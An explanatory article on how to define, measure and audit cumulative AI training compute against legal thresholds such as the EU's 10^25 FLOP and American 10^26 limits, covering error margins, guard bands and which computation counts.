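# How to measure cumulative training compute over an audit window

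## Training compute and the laws that set limits by it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states use it to decide which models their rules cover. If training a model takes more than a set number of operations, such as 10^25, its developer must test the model, publish information about it or notify a regulator. Applying such a limit requires someone to count the operations and someone else to check the count. The checker usually sees one datacenter for a specified period, called the audit window, but must work out the total for a model whose training may have begun earlier and in another building.

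### Basic terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with one Nvidia A100, a chip that runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s running for a week. In practice it would take more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Rules can set thresholds for either quantity. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set one reporting threshold for the total operations used to train a model and another for the operations per second a computing cluster could perform. The cluster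 threshold applied to owners of large clusters even if they trained nothing on them.

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many such operations at once, and developers link thousands of these chips to train a large model. The model is a huge set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, the chips repeatedly pass data through the model and adjust the parameters for days or months. Pre-training is the first long run, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text or other data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

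Inference means running a model to get output without changing its parameters. Every answer to a user is inference, and so are the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. This overlap is one reason that separating training from other work takes some care. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of a run. A developer can use it to resume training after a breakdown or to continue training at another site.

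### The total for a model and the total for a site

"Cumulative training compute" can mean the FLOP spent on one model over its whole life, across all sites, or the FLOP that one site performed during a period, for all models. The laws limit the total for a model, but datacenter records give the total for a site.

A hypothetical site has 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and an audit window of 90 days. If an H100 reaches at most about 989 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit format, the site could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in the window. In this example it performed 5 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 3 × 10^25 went into training a model called A and 2 × 10^25 into experiments and answering users. Model A arrived at the site as a checkpoint that had already taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

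The life total of A is then 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This exceeds a limit of 10^26, although the site performed only half that many operations during the audit. An auditor who counted only the site's work would have cleared the model. The site's total can't be worked out from A's total either, because most of A's operations were performed at another datacenter, and A's total excludes the site's 2 × 10^25 FLOP of other work. If that other work had been an undeclared second model, it would have passed the European limit of 10^25 on its own. An auditor therefore needs A's opening balance, meaning the FLOP the developer had used on it before the window began, and a breakdown of the site's work by use.

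### The limits in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Limit | What follows from passing it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^23 FLOP | An indication that the model is "general-purpose", with duties of documentation | Duties since August 2025 |
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, secure and report | Duties since August 2025 |
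| California | 10^26 operations | The model counts as a frontier model under Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 operations | The model falls under the RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10^26 operations | The model falls under the state's frontier AI law | Annual audits from 2028 |

The thresholds have different legal effects. The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's guidelines. Together with a test of whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text, it helps a developer tell whether the EU's AI Act treats the model as general-purpose. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself. A developer that passes it must notify the Commission, and Heim and Koessler list the other duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against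 intrusion. Passing 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk, so the developer may still argue that its model poses none. A developer cannot make that argument against California's figure, because it is part of the definition of a frontier model.

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is subject to the EU's heavier duties but falls outside all three state laws. The laws also differ in which compute they count toward the total, and the EU has its own list of what to include. At full speed, the hypothetical site would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a week and 10^26 in about 71 days, both within a single audit window.

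The American use of 10^26 as a threshold dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same figure later that year in a bill that would require developers to submit their largest models to the Department of Energy for testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

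### The dispute over a federal limit of 10^25

The United States has no federal law that sets limits by training compute. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Congress had yet to pass any federal AI law in mid-October 2026, when news came out that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was showing a draft bill to members. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft on 17 October in a post that he headed with a question about whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. In the post, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

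Safety advocates disliked the draft for the opposite reason. They argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised a revision within days, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The dispute resumed at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. David Sacks replied on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the leading models are at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, and that smaller developers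 would find compliance costs harder to absorb than their richer competitors would. The 10^25 figure comes from the October draft, which Anthropic has said it will revise, so it may not be in a bill that Congress votes on.

Estimates of compute growth give some support to Sacks's "eventually". Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace the frontier moves a hundredfold in a little over three years, and it has moved roughly that far relative to the EU's 10^25 threshold since legislators settled on it in December 2023. As computation gets cheaper, less wealthy developers also reach the same threshold.

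A developer that passes a law's compute limit may still be exempt, depending on the law's other conditions. Anthropic's published framework of June 2026 covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A startup that passed 10^25 FLOP but met neither financial condition would be exempt under such a rule. The draft bill itself is private and may or may not include these conditions. A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, ties audits to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). When a law sets both a compute limit and a financial test, a FLOP count alone can show that a developer is exempt, but not that it is covered.

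The state limits could change too, because the October draft would override certain state laws, according to CNA. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants a federal bill to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Under such a bill, a developer could face a federal limit of 10^25 and a state limit of 10^26 for the same training run.

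### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is attractive as a basis for legal limits mostly because it can be estimated before training and checked afterwards by outsiders. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data before the run starts, and those choices largely determine the number of operations, so a regulator can ask for an estimate in advance. Outsiders can check the figure later because the work takes place on chips that somebody owns, powers and often rents out. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider could confirm how much computation a customer used without learning how the customer's model works. They add that compute tracks capability, citing scaling laws, the regular relation researchers have found between the compute in a training run and how well the resulting model predicts data. This makes a limit harder to evade, since a developer that cuts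 its compute will generally get a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high limit also tends to leave out small firms and universities.

Critics reply that the number of operations is too weak a guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations every year, so a model below a fixed limit may in time match one that was above it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. (Those shares date from 2024, before developers put much more computation into reinforcement learning.) Two models with nearly the same FLOP total may therefore differ a great deal in ability, and a small specialised model may be much more dangerous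 than some large ones. Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique Heim and Koessler try to answer, also expected compute limits to go out of date quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing common limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other measurements, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*.

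Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They want compute to serve as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention, with tests of the model then determining what safeguards it needs. That seems a good answer for models above the limit, and perplexity doesn't replace compute as the filter, since nobody can measure the perplexity of a model that does not exist yet. It helps less with a dangerous model below the limit, which the filter misses. Heim and Koessler leave such cases to other laws, which they admit cover them only in part. They also don't find it obvious which way a limit should move over time, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and any evidence that the models just above it are harmless are reasons to raise it.

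The claim that compute is easy to measure also needs qualifying. The same paper acknowledges that no standard method existed in 2024, but argues that the details hardly matter when compute quadruples every year. That is reasonable for choosing a limit, because an error of 30%, the margin that the Commission's guidelines tolerate in an estimate, equals about ten weeks of growth at that rate. An auditor, however, has to determine whether training compute exceeded a limit already set. Estimates of 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP differ by only about 22%, but they fall on opposite sides of the state laws' limit of 10^26 FLOP.

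### Who can check today

The European Commission currently has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents and information from developers, evaluating models itself and imposing fines. It could also demand the records behind a compute estimate.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Their scope will determine how much they verify training compute, because an auditor can review all of a company's safety procedures without recalculating the compute used in any training run.

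Elsewhere, the developer supplies the compute figure. California's law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this arrangement and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. A FLOP total should be harder to game than a narrative about risk, because it has to be consistent with the number of chips used and the hours they ran, but only if someone compares them. A Californian developer whose own count stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP has no frontier model to report on, so the state may have the least reason to check the developers closest to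 the limit.

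## Writing a compute claim that can be checked

Two honest people could read the same datacenter records and disagree about whether "we trained below 10^26 FLOP" is true. One might count only the final training run, while the other also includes the compute used to produce the checkpoint that the run started from, and the wording allows either count.

Measurement specialists require a quantity to be defined closely enough to have essentially one true value before they test it against a limit, and such sentences don't meet that requirement. It comes from JCGM 106, a guide by a joint committee of eight international measurement and accreditation bodies on how to decide whether a measured item meets a stated limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reprints the guide, and the committee's more recent overview, JCGM (2023), still lists it. The mercury in a litre of waste water meets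 the requirement, but training compute does so only when the parties have agreed what to count.

Each compute claim has to state its own definitions. A company reporting its finances can take them from accounting rules, but compute had no such standard when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted in an undated article that record-keeping sometimes differed even between divisions of one large company.

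### An invented site

This example uses a second hypothetical site, which has 16,384 H100 chips like the one above but different records. The audit window is 90 days, or 2,160 hours, so the operator must account for 16,384 × 2,160 = 35.39 million chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it was busy.

| Use at the invented site | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
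|---|---|---|
| One training run, for model M | 24.00 | 67.8% |
| Inference | 8.00 | 22.6% |
| Idle | 2.00 | 5.7% |
| Unexplained | 1.39 | 3.9% |
| Total | 35.39 | 100% |

"Unexplained" means that no verified record shows what the chips were doing. Either lost logs or a secret training run would put chip-hours in that row. All the figures in the table measure time, so converting the 24.00 million chip-hours into FLOP also requires the chips' peak rate and their utilisation, which is the share of that rate that useful model arithmetic reached.

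### The eight parts of a claim

A checkable claim has eight parts: its subject, the operations counted, the activities included, the audit window with its opening balance, the number and its direction, the method, the error margin, and the records kept as evidence.

A compute claim can cover a model, a site or a customer. Since the legal limits apply to models, a claim about a limit should name the model and its ancestors, meaning the checkpoints it started from and any models whose parameters the developer merged into it. Otherwise, a developer could use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in three runs of 4 × 10^25, each continuing from the one before, and truthfully report every run as below 10^26. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) prevent this where one developer does all the work, because they treat everything the developer does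 to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model.

A claim about a site covers all the work in one datacenter, and a claim about a customer covers everything one client ran on a cloud provider's chips. These claims are easier to support because the party making them usually owns the relevant records. But if a customer rents from two cloud providers, neither will see the customer's total compute.

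An auditor may need more than one kind of claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates checking declared uses of AI chips from checking that there are no undeclared ones. At the invented site, an auditor could confirm everything the operator declared about M and still not know whether the unexplained 1.39 million chip-hours also went into it. To resolve this, the operator would also have to make a site claim accounting for all 35.39 million chip-hours.

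A compute claim needs to define what it counts as an operation, because AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step. Chip makers count that step as two operations when they quote a peak rate. An operator that counted it as one would report a training run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP as 7 × 10^25. An operator could also give low-precision operations less weight. The European Commission has ruled this out and counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision.

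The list of activities determines which jobs go into the total. Suppose the invented site used part of its 8.00 million inference chip-hours to generate text that the operator then used to train M. If the claim gives only a figure for "training", the operator can reasonably leave those hours out, and a critic can just as reasonably include them. Each law may have its own rules on this, but the claim has to list the activities so that the auditor can tell which jobs to count.

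A vague audit window causes smaller errors, but they can be significant at a large site. "The first quarter" has 90 days in most years and 91 in a leap year. One day at the invented site is 393,216 chip-hours, more than a quarter of the unexplained amount. Leaving out the opening balance causes a much larger error, as the case of model A showed.

The number needs to be labelled "at most", "at least" or "best estimate", because each calls for different evidence. To show that M took at least 10^26 FLOP, an auditor needs verified records that add up to that much, and gaps elsewhere don't matter. To show that M took at most 10^26, the operator has to account for the gaps too. With a best estimate, the true total may well be higher, so if a regulator reads a developer's best estimate as a ceiling, a model can exceed the limit without anyone having lied. "Below 10^26" is an upper bound, but it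 doesn't give the auditor a specific total to compare with the records, since 2 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^25 would both satisfy it.

The European Commission accepts training compute calculated from either chip use or the model's architecture. If an auditor's figure is 20% higher than the operator's, the auditor needs to know the operator's method and inputs to tell whether the operator assumed a lower utilisation or forgot a run.

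The operator should state the estimate's error margin, because it determines which claims the estimate can support. An estimate of 9 × 10^25 is good evidence that the total is below 10^26 if it is accurate to within 5%, but poor evidence if it is accurate only to within 30%. The operator should also state what the percentage is relative to and how confident it is that the true total lies within the range.

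Finally, the operator has to promise to keep records for long enough. If it deletes job logs after 60 days, the logs for the first 30 days of a 90-day window are gone by the time the window closes. At the invented site, that would leave 11.8 million chip-hours without job logs. Even if the claim were true, the auditor would have lost the best way to check it.

### The claim rewritten

With all eight parts in place, the operator of the invented site would write something like this:

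> Model M, together with every checkpoint and model whose parameters went into it, took at most 10^26 FLOP to train. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication, in any number format. We count pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of our own synthetic training data. We leave out evaluations, answers to users and experiments whose results we discarded. The count ends at 24:00 UTC on 31 March 2026. Our best estimate of the total, E, is the sum of an opening balance of B FLOP at 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2026 and R FLOP in the 90 days after that. We calculated R from chip-hours, peak rate and measured utilisation, and B from the logs of the earlier runs. We are 95% confident that the true total lies within 30% of E. Until 31 March 2031 we will keep the job logs, training logs, checkpoints and power readings behind these figures, and the verifier may inspect them.

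The operator has to replace the letters with figures. This version is much easier to prove wrong than the original sentence. An auditor could refute it by finding an ancestor missing from B or a February fine-tuning job missing from R. The operator also can no longer choose a definition after seeing the total.

### From the legal limit to the target count

An auditor should compare the estimate with the target count, which depends on the legal limit and the error margin. Comparing it with the limit itself isn't enough, because the true total may be on the other side of the limit.

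Call the estimate E, the margin m and the legal limit L. If m is a percentage of the estimate, the true total lies between E(1 − m) and E(1 + m). The model is below the limit if even the top of that range is under it:

E(1 + m) < L, which is the same as E < L/(1 + m).

The model is above the limit if even the bottom of the range is over it:

E(1 − m) > L, which is the same as E > L/(1 − m).

In every other case, the limit falls inside the range and the result is undecided. For L = 10^26 and m = 30%, the target counts are 10^26/1.3 = 7.7 × 10^25 and 10^26/0.7 = 1.43 × 10^26. The 30% is a European figure, and this example assumes that it also applies to the American limit of 10^26. For the European limit of 10^25, both target counts are ten times smaller.

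| Error margin | Below 10^26 if the estimate is under | Above 10^26 if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10^25 | 1.11 × 10^26 |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.43 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 6.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

With a 30% margin, the undecided zone is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP wide, about two-thirds of the limit, and estimates of 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 both fall well inside it. By the same inequalities, an estimate settles a case only if its margin is smaller than the distance between the estimate and the limit, divided by the estimate. That means a margin under about 9% for an estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 and under about 11% for one of 9 × 10^25.

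A 30% margin has different effects depending on whether it is a percentage of the estimate or of the true total. If it is a percentage of the true total, that total lies between E/1.3 and E/0.7, and the target counts become 7.0 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26. An estimate of 7.3 × 10^25 puts the model below the threshold if the margin is a percentage of the estimate, but leaves the result undecided if it is a percentage of the true total. The European Commission defines its margin as 30% "of the reported estimate".

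### Guard bands

Inspectors in other fields have long based their decisions on a boundary set apart from the legal limit. OIML calls the gap between the two a guard band. Under guarded acceptance, inspectors accept an item only if it is safely inside the limit, and in the compute example the guard band runs from 7.7 × 10^25 to 10^26. Under guarded rejection, they reject an item only if it is safely outside the limit, and the band runs from 10^26 to 1.43 × 10^26.

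Speeding tickets are the closest parallel. In an example from the OIML guide, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, meaning that the likely true speeds have a standard deviation of 2% of the reading. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit need a reading of at least 100/(1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. The 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 99.9% one-sided confidence in a normal distribution. If L is the limit and m is 0.02 × 3.09, the formula is L/(1 − m).

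The margin therefore depends on both the uncertainty of the measurement and the confidence that the inspector wants. If 30% is twice the standard uncertainty, a model estimated at exactly 7.7 × 10^25 has a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. The chance is about 16% if 30% is only one standard uncertainty. This is why the rewritten claim includes "95% confident".

Moving the boundary makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely. A false clearance means clearing a model that is over the limit, and a false alarm means failing to clear one that is under it. The table below assumes that an auditor must either clear a model or not, and that estimates are normally distributed around the true total with a standard deviation of 15%.

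| Clear the model if the estimate is under | Chance of clearing a model truly at 1.1 × 10^26 | Chance of not clearing a model truly at 9 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (no guard band) | 27% | 23% |
| 9.1 × 10^25 | 12% | 47% |
| 7.7 × 10^25 | 2% | 83% |

The strictest boundary nearly always catches the larger model, but it also fails to clear most developers whose models are 10% below the limit. The three-way rule labels these developers "undecided" rather than "above", which is fairer but still doesn't clear them. Reducing both mistakes together requires better measurement. With a standard deviation of 5% and no guard band, the chances in the top row fall to about 3% and 1%.

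These probabilities suit radars better than datacenters. The OIML guide assumes that inspectors have already corrected for every known systematic error, so only random error remains. But errors in a compute estimate often go in one direction; for example, a forgotten training run always makes the total too low. A guard band also doesn't help much against an operator who falsifies the records, because the operator can choose a figure well below the target count.

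### The European margin and estimates near the limit

The European Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute by any method, as long as the result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. It expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer that notifies the Commission of a model over 10^25 FLOP must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe any approximations behind it.

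The Commission tells developers to compare the estimate itself with the threshold of 10^25. Neither the guidelines' section on systemic-risk models nor the annex on training compute makes an exception when the estimate's 30% range includes the threshold. Developers must notify within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold, and otherwise must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 therefore leads to monitoring, although the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. An estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 leads to notification, although the true total could be as low as 7.7 × 10^24. Metrologists call this rule simple acceptance, or shared risk, because each side bears some of the mistakes. The chance of a mistake approaches 50% when the estimate is close to the threshold.

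Under one passage, a developer may have to notify before training is complete if it can foresee that reaching the threshold is "reasonably likely". If a model's compute is estimated at 9 × 10^24 with a standard deviation of 15%, it has a 23% chance of being over 10^25. The passage doesn't give a percentage, so the developer has to judge whether 23% is "reasonably likely".

Simply accepting a developer's compute claim seems tolerable in Europe because neither an overcount nor an undercount permanently settles which duties apply. A developer that notifies can still contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission will then consider how far the total exceeds the threshold. The Commission can also impose the heavier duties on a model counted as below 10^25 by designating it on other grounds.

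A developer could exploit the 30% margin because it chooses which figure to report. Suppose that its engineers privately put the total at 1.2 × 10^25. Read literally, the margin would let the developer report 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, because 1.2 × 10^25 is within 30% of 9.3 × 10^24. In the same way, it could report any total below 1.3 × 10^25 as under the threshold. The main safeguard is the duty to document assumptions, since a figure that low would need an input, such as utilisation, that doesn't match the site's own logs. A developer that relied on this reading would also be taking a legal risk, because the guidelines do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

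### Settling an undecided result

Measurement standards offer limited help with the undecided zone. BSI's *Statistical methods. Guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* excludes rules on how to act after an inconclusive test. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for laboratories by ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, splits the undecided zone at the limit, into "conditional pass" and "conditional fail". Under that scheme, 9 × 10^25 would be a conditional pass and 1.1 × 10^26 a conditional fail. These labels are more informative than "undecided", but a regulator can't tell from them whether the law applies.

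Another of OIML's examples, from food safety, offers a more useful practice. A laboratory screens farm animals for a banned steroid, with a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. It treats samples at 2.37 or above as suspect and sends them for a confirmation test. An inconclusive compute estimate could likewise lead to a second, more exact count, for example one using measured utilisation instead of an assumed figure.

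A second count works only if the operator wants to resolve the doubt, and the three-way rule can give the operator a reason not to. Poor records widen the margin, which makes it harder to clear a model. That is an appropriate penalty, but a wider margin also makes it harder to find that the model exceeded the limit. With a 50% margin, the upper target count is 2.0 × 10^26, and with a 100% margin, no estimate would be large enough to support that finding.

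Sports testing avoids this problem by not letting the party doing the measuring set the margin. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency calculates its guard band from the largest uncertainty it accepts, so the band is the same for every laboratory. A compute agreement could likewise fix m at 30% and treat an operator's claim as unsupported if its records can't support that accuracy.

If a case is still undecided after the second count, the default should depend on the consequences of treating the model as covered. For a duty to notify or to publish information, treating it as covered seems reasonable, because the operator controls the records and a mistake does only modest harm. Some developers whose true total is 9 × 10^25 will do paperwork that the law doesn't require. A fine or an order to stop training needs a different default. OIML notes that inspectors often use guarded rejection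 when they want clear evidence before taking a negative action, which here would mean requiring an estimate above 1.43 × 10^26.

The parties should agree on all of this before measuring because, as ILAC explains, the same measurement can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. With an estimate of 8 × 10^25, a model passes if the margin is 20% but is left undecided if the margin is 30%, so an operator or verifier who chooses the margin after seeing the estimate is also choosing the result.

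## Deciding which computation counts

Much of the computation behind an AI model happens outside its main training run. Developers try out methods on smaller models and use other models to write training material or grade the new model's answers. They also test the finished model and often train it further after release. Every rule for totalling training compute includes some of this work and leaves out the rest. Four sets of rules, applied below to the same hypothetical model, give totals from 7.5 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That spread is far wider than the 30% error the EU tolerates in an estimate.

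The most detailed official list of which computation counts is in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The Commission has said that the list may change as technology evolves, so anyone reporting compute should state which version they used. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, but it describes the 2025 text, so those dates are probably errors rather than evidence of a revision.

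### What the European Commission counts

The Commission counts computation more narrowly for the 10^23 limit than for the 10^25 limit. For the 10^23 limit, which helps to show whether a model is general-purpose, a developer counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 limit, the developer counts the "cumulative" total. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, includes in that total all activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

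The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It considers a complete list impossible because methods change so quickly, so it gives examples of what counts and what doesn't.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. A reward model scores another model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Merging combines the parameters of several models into one set.

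| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes directly to what the model can do |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed the whole batch to select the best |
| Training the parameters that the developer merged, averaged or started from | Yes | The new model inherits the results of that training |
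| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the teachers used in distillation | No | None given |
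| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
| Recomputing intermediate results during training | No | It only saves memory |

The rule on discarded samples can make a large difference. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. Counting only the samples it kept would reduce the generation part of the total by 90%.

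The Commission says that developers "need not" include the activities marked "No", but they may. Two developers could therefore do identical work, follow the guidelines and still report different totals because only one counted its experiments.

### Borderline cases in the European list

Discarded samples can be hard to distinguish from failed experiments. If the developer in the example keeps 10 of the 100 samples, it has to count the compute for all 100, but if it keeps none, it can call the batch a failed experiment and count nothing. Suppose it spends 10^25 FLOP generating ten equal batches and trains on samples from only one of them. It has to count all 10^25 FLOP if the batches are a single project, but only 10^24 if they are ten separate experiments, nine of which failed. A claim could prevent this by treating all data generated for the same purpose as one batch.

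Publishing synthetic data may also remove from the total the computation used to generate it. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer that collects text from the web may not know which parts a model wrote. A developer knows where its own data came from, but the exemption, read literally, would still cover a dataset that it generated, published and then trained on. To close this kind of loophole, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests generally exempting free, open resources but allowing regulators to count anything that the same developer released shortly before work on the new model began, for example within six months.

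The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. The parameter updates clearly count, but the model's attempts at the tasks may take much more computation than the updates. Since the attempts are unpublished model output used in training, the natural reading is that they are private synthetic data and all count, including the ones that scored badly. Training the reward model that scores them doesn't count, but running it seems to, because the Commission exempts only the training of such models and its general rule covers everything that contributes to capabilities.

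Developers will probably settle many of these questions in private conversations with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and plans to use its formal powers where discussion isn't enough. A developer that gets an answer this way should include it in its compute claim, because an outside auditor couldn't otherwise know about it.

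### A two-question test

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, propose a general test instead of a list. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, its science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. For any activity, they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
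2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the current state of that particular model?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question distinguishes work useful only for this model from work whose results could train any model.

Their clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and used the result to update its parameters, which took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the updates would leave out more than 99% of this computation. Erben and colleagues count the search too, because the positions it produced reflected the program's skill at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different program. The same reasoning applies to a language model's attempts in reinforcement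 learning, so here the test gives the same result as the natural reading of the European list.

A second example, AllenAI's language model Tülu 405B, shows how the test divides a single procedure. Its developers used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the better one. First, several models, including the version of Tülu about to be tuned, answered a set of prompts. Another capable model graded the answers, and the developers paired useful ones with less useful ones. The starting version of Tülu then calculated how likely it was to give each answer, and the training compared these probabilities with those of the version being tuned.

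Anyone could reuse the prompts, answers, grades and pairs to train another model, so the study leaves out the computation that produced them. It counts the parameter updates and the computation of the probabilities, which are useful only for Tülu. The tuning used about 150 million tokens, and Tülu has 405 billion parameters. At eight operations per parameter per token, six for training and two for calculating the starting version's probabilities, the tuning took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the base model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 80,000 times as much. The tuning raised Tülu's average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

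### The 20% significance test

The study includes a rule that spares auditors from arguing over amounts as small as one part in 80,000. Developers may leave operations out of detailed tracking if all such operations together make up less than 20% of the total. The regulator can still ask for a full count of any technique that concerns it. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is slightly more than the error they found in compute estimates, even after averaging two methods.

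That suits their purpose of finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but it is too lenient for an audit against a fixed limit. They imply that the untracked operations also stay out of the total unless the regulator asks for them. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could then leave out 19% of it and report 9.7 × 10^25, just below the American limit.

Training that accounts for less than 20% of the computation can also produce much of a model's capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in computing, gives an example in an article co-written with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after it, though this stage took only about a fifth as much computation as pre-training. That is about 17% of the two combined, so the study's rule would let a developer leave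 it out of detailed tracking. A regulator could request the figures, but it would first have to know that the technique was important.

### Synthetic data and combined models

The study departs from the Commission's guidelines most clearly on synthetic data. Under its two questions, synthetic text is much like human-written text, because a developer can store it, sell it or use it to train several models. Erben and colleagues therefore leave out the computation used to generate it. They also point out that an auditor may be unable to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. Counting that computation could also put a developer that generates its own data at a disadvantage to one that buys the same data.

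They also argue that the amount of computation per sample varies too much. One developer might keep the best of 10 answers while another keeps the best of 100, so equally good data may take ten times as much computation. This is a good reason not to assume a standard amount per sample, but the computation that took place can still be counted. If the developer generated the data on its own chips, the job logs will show how long the whole batch took.

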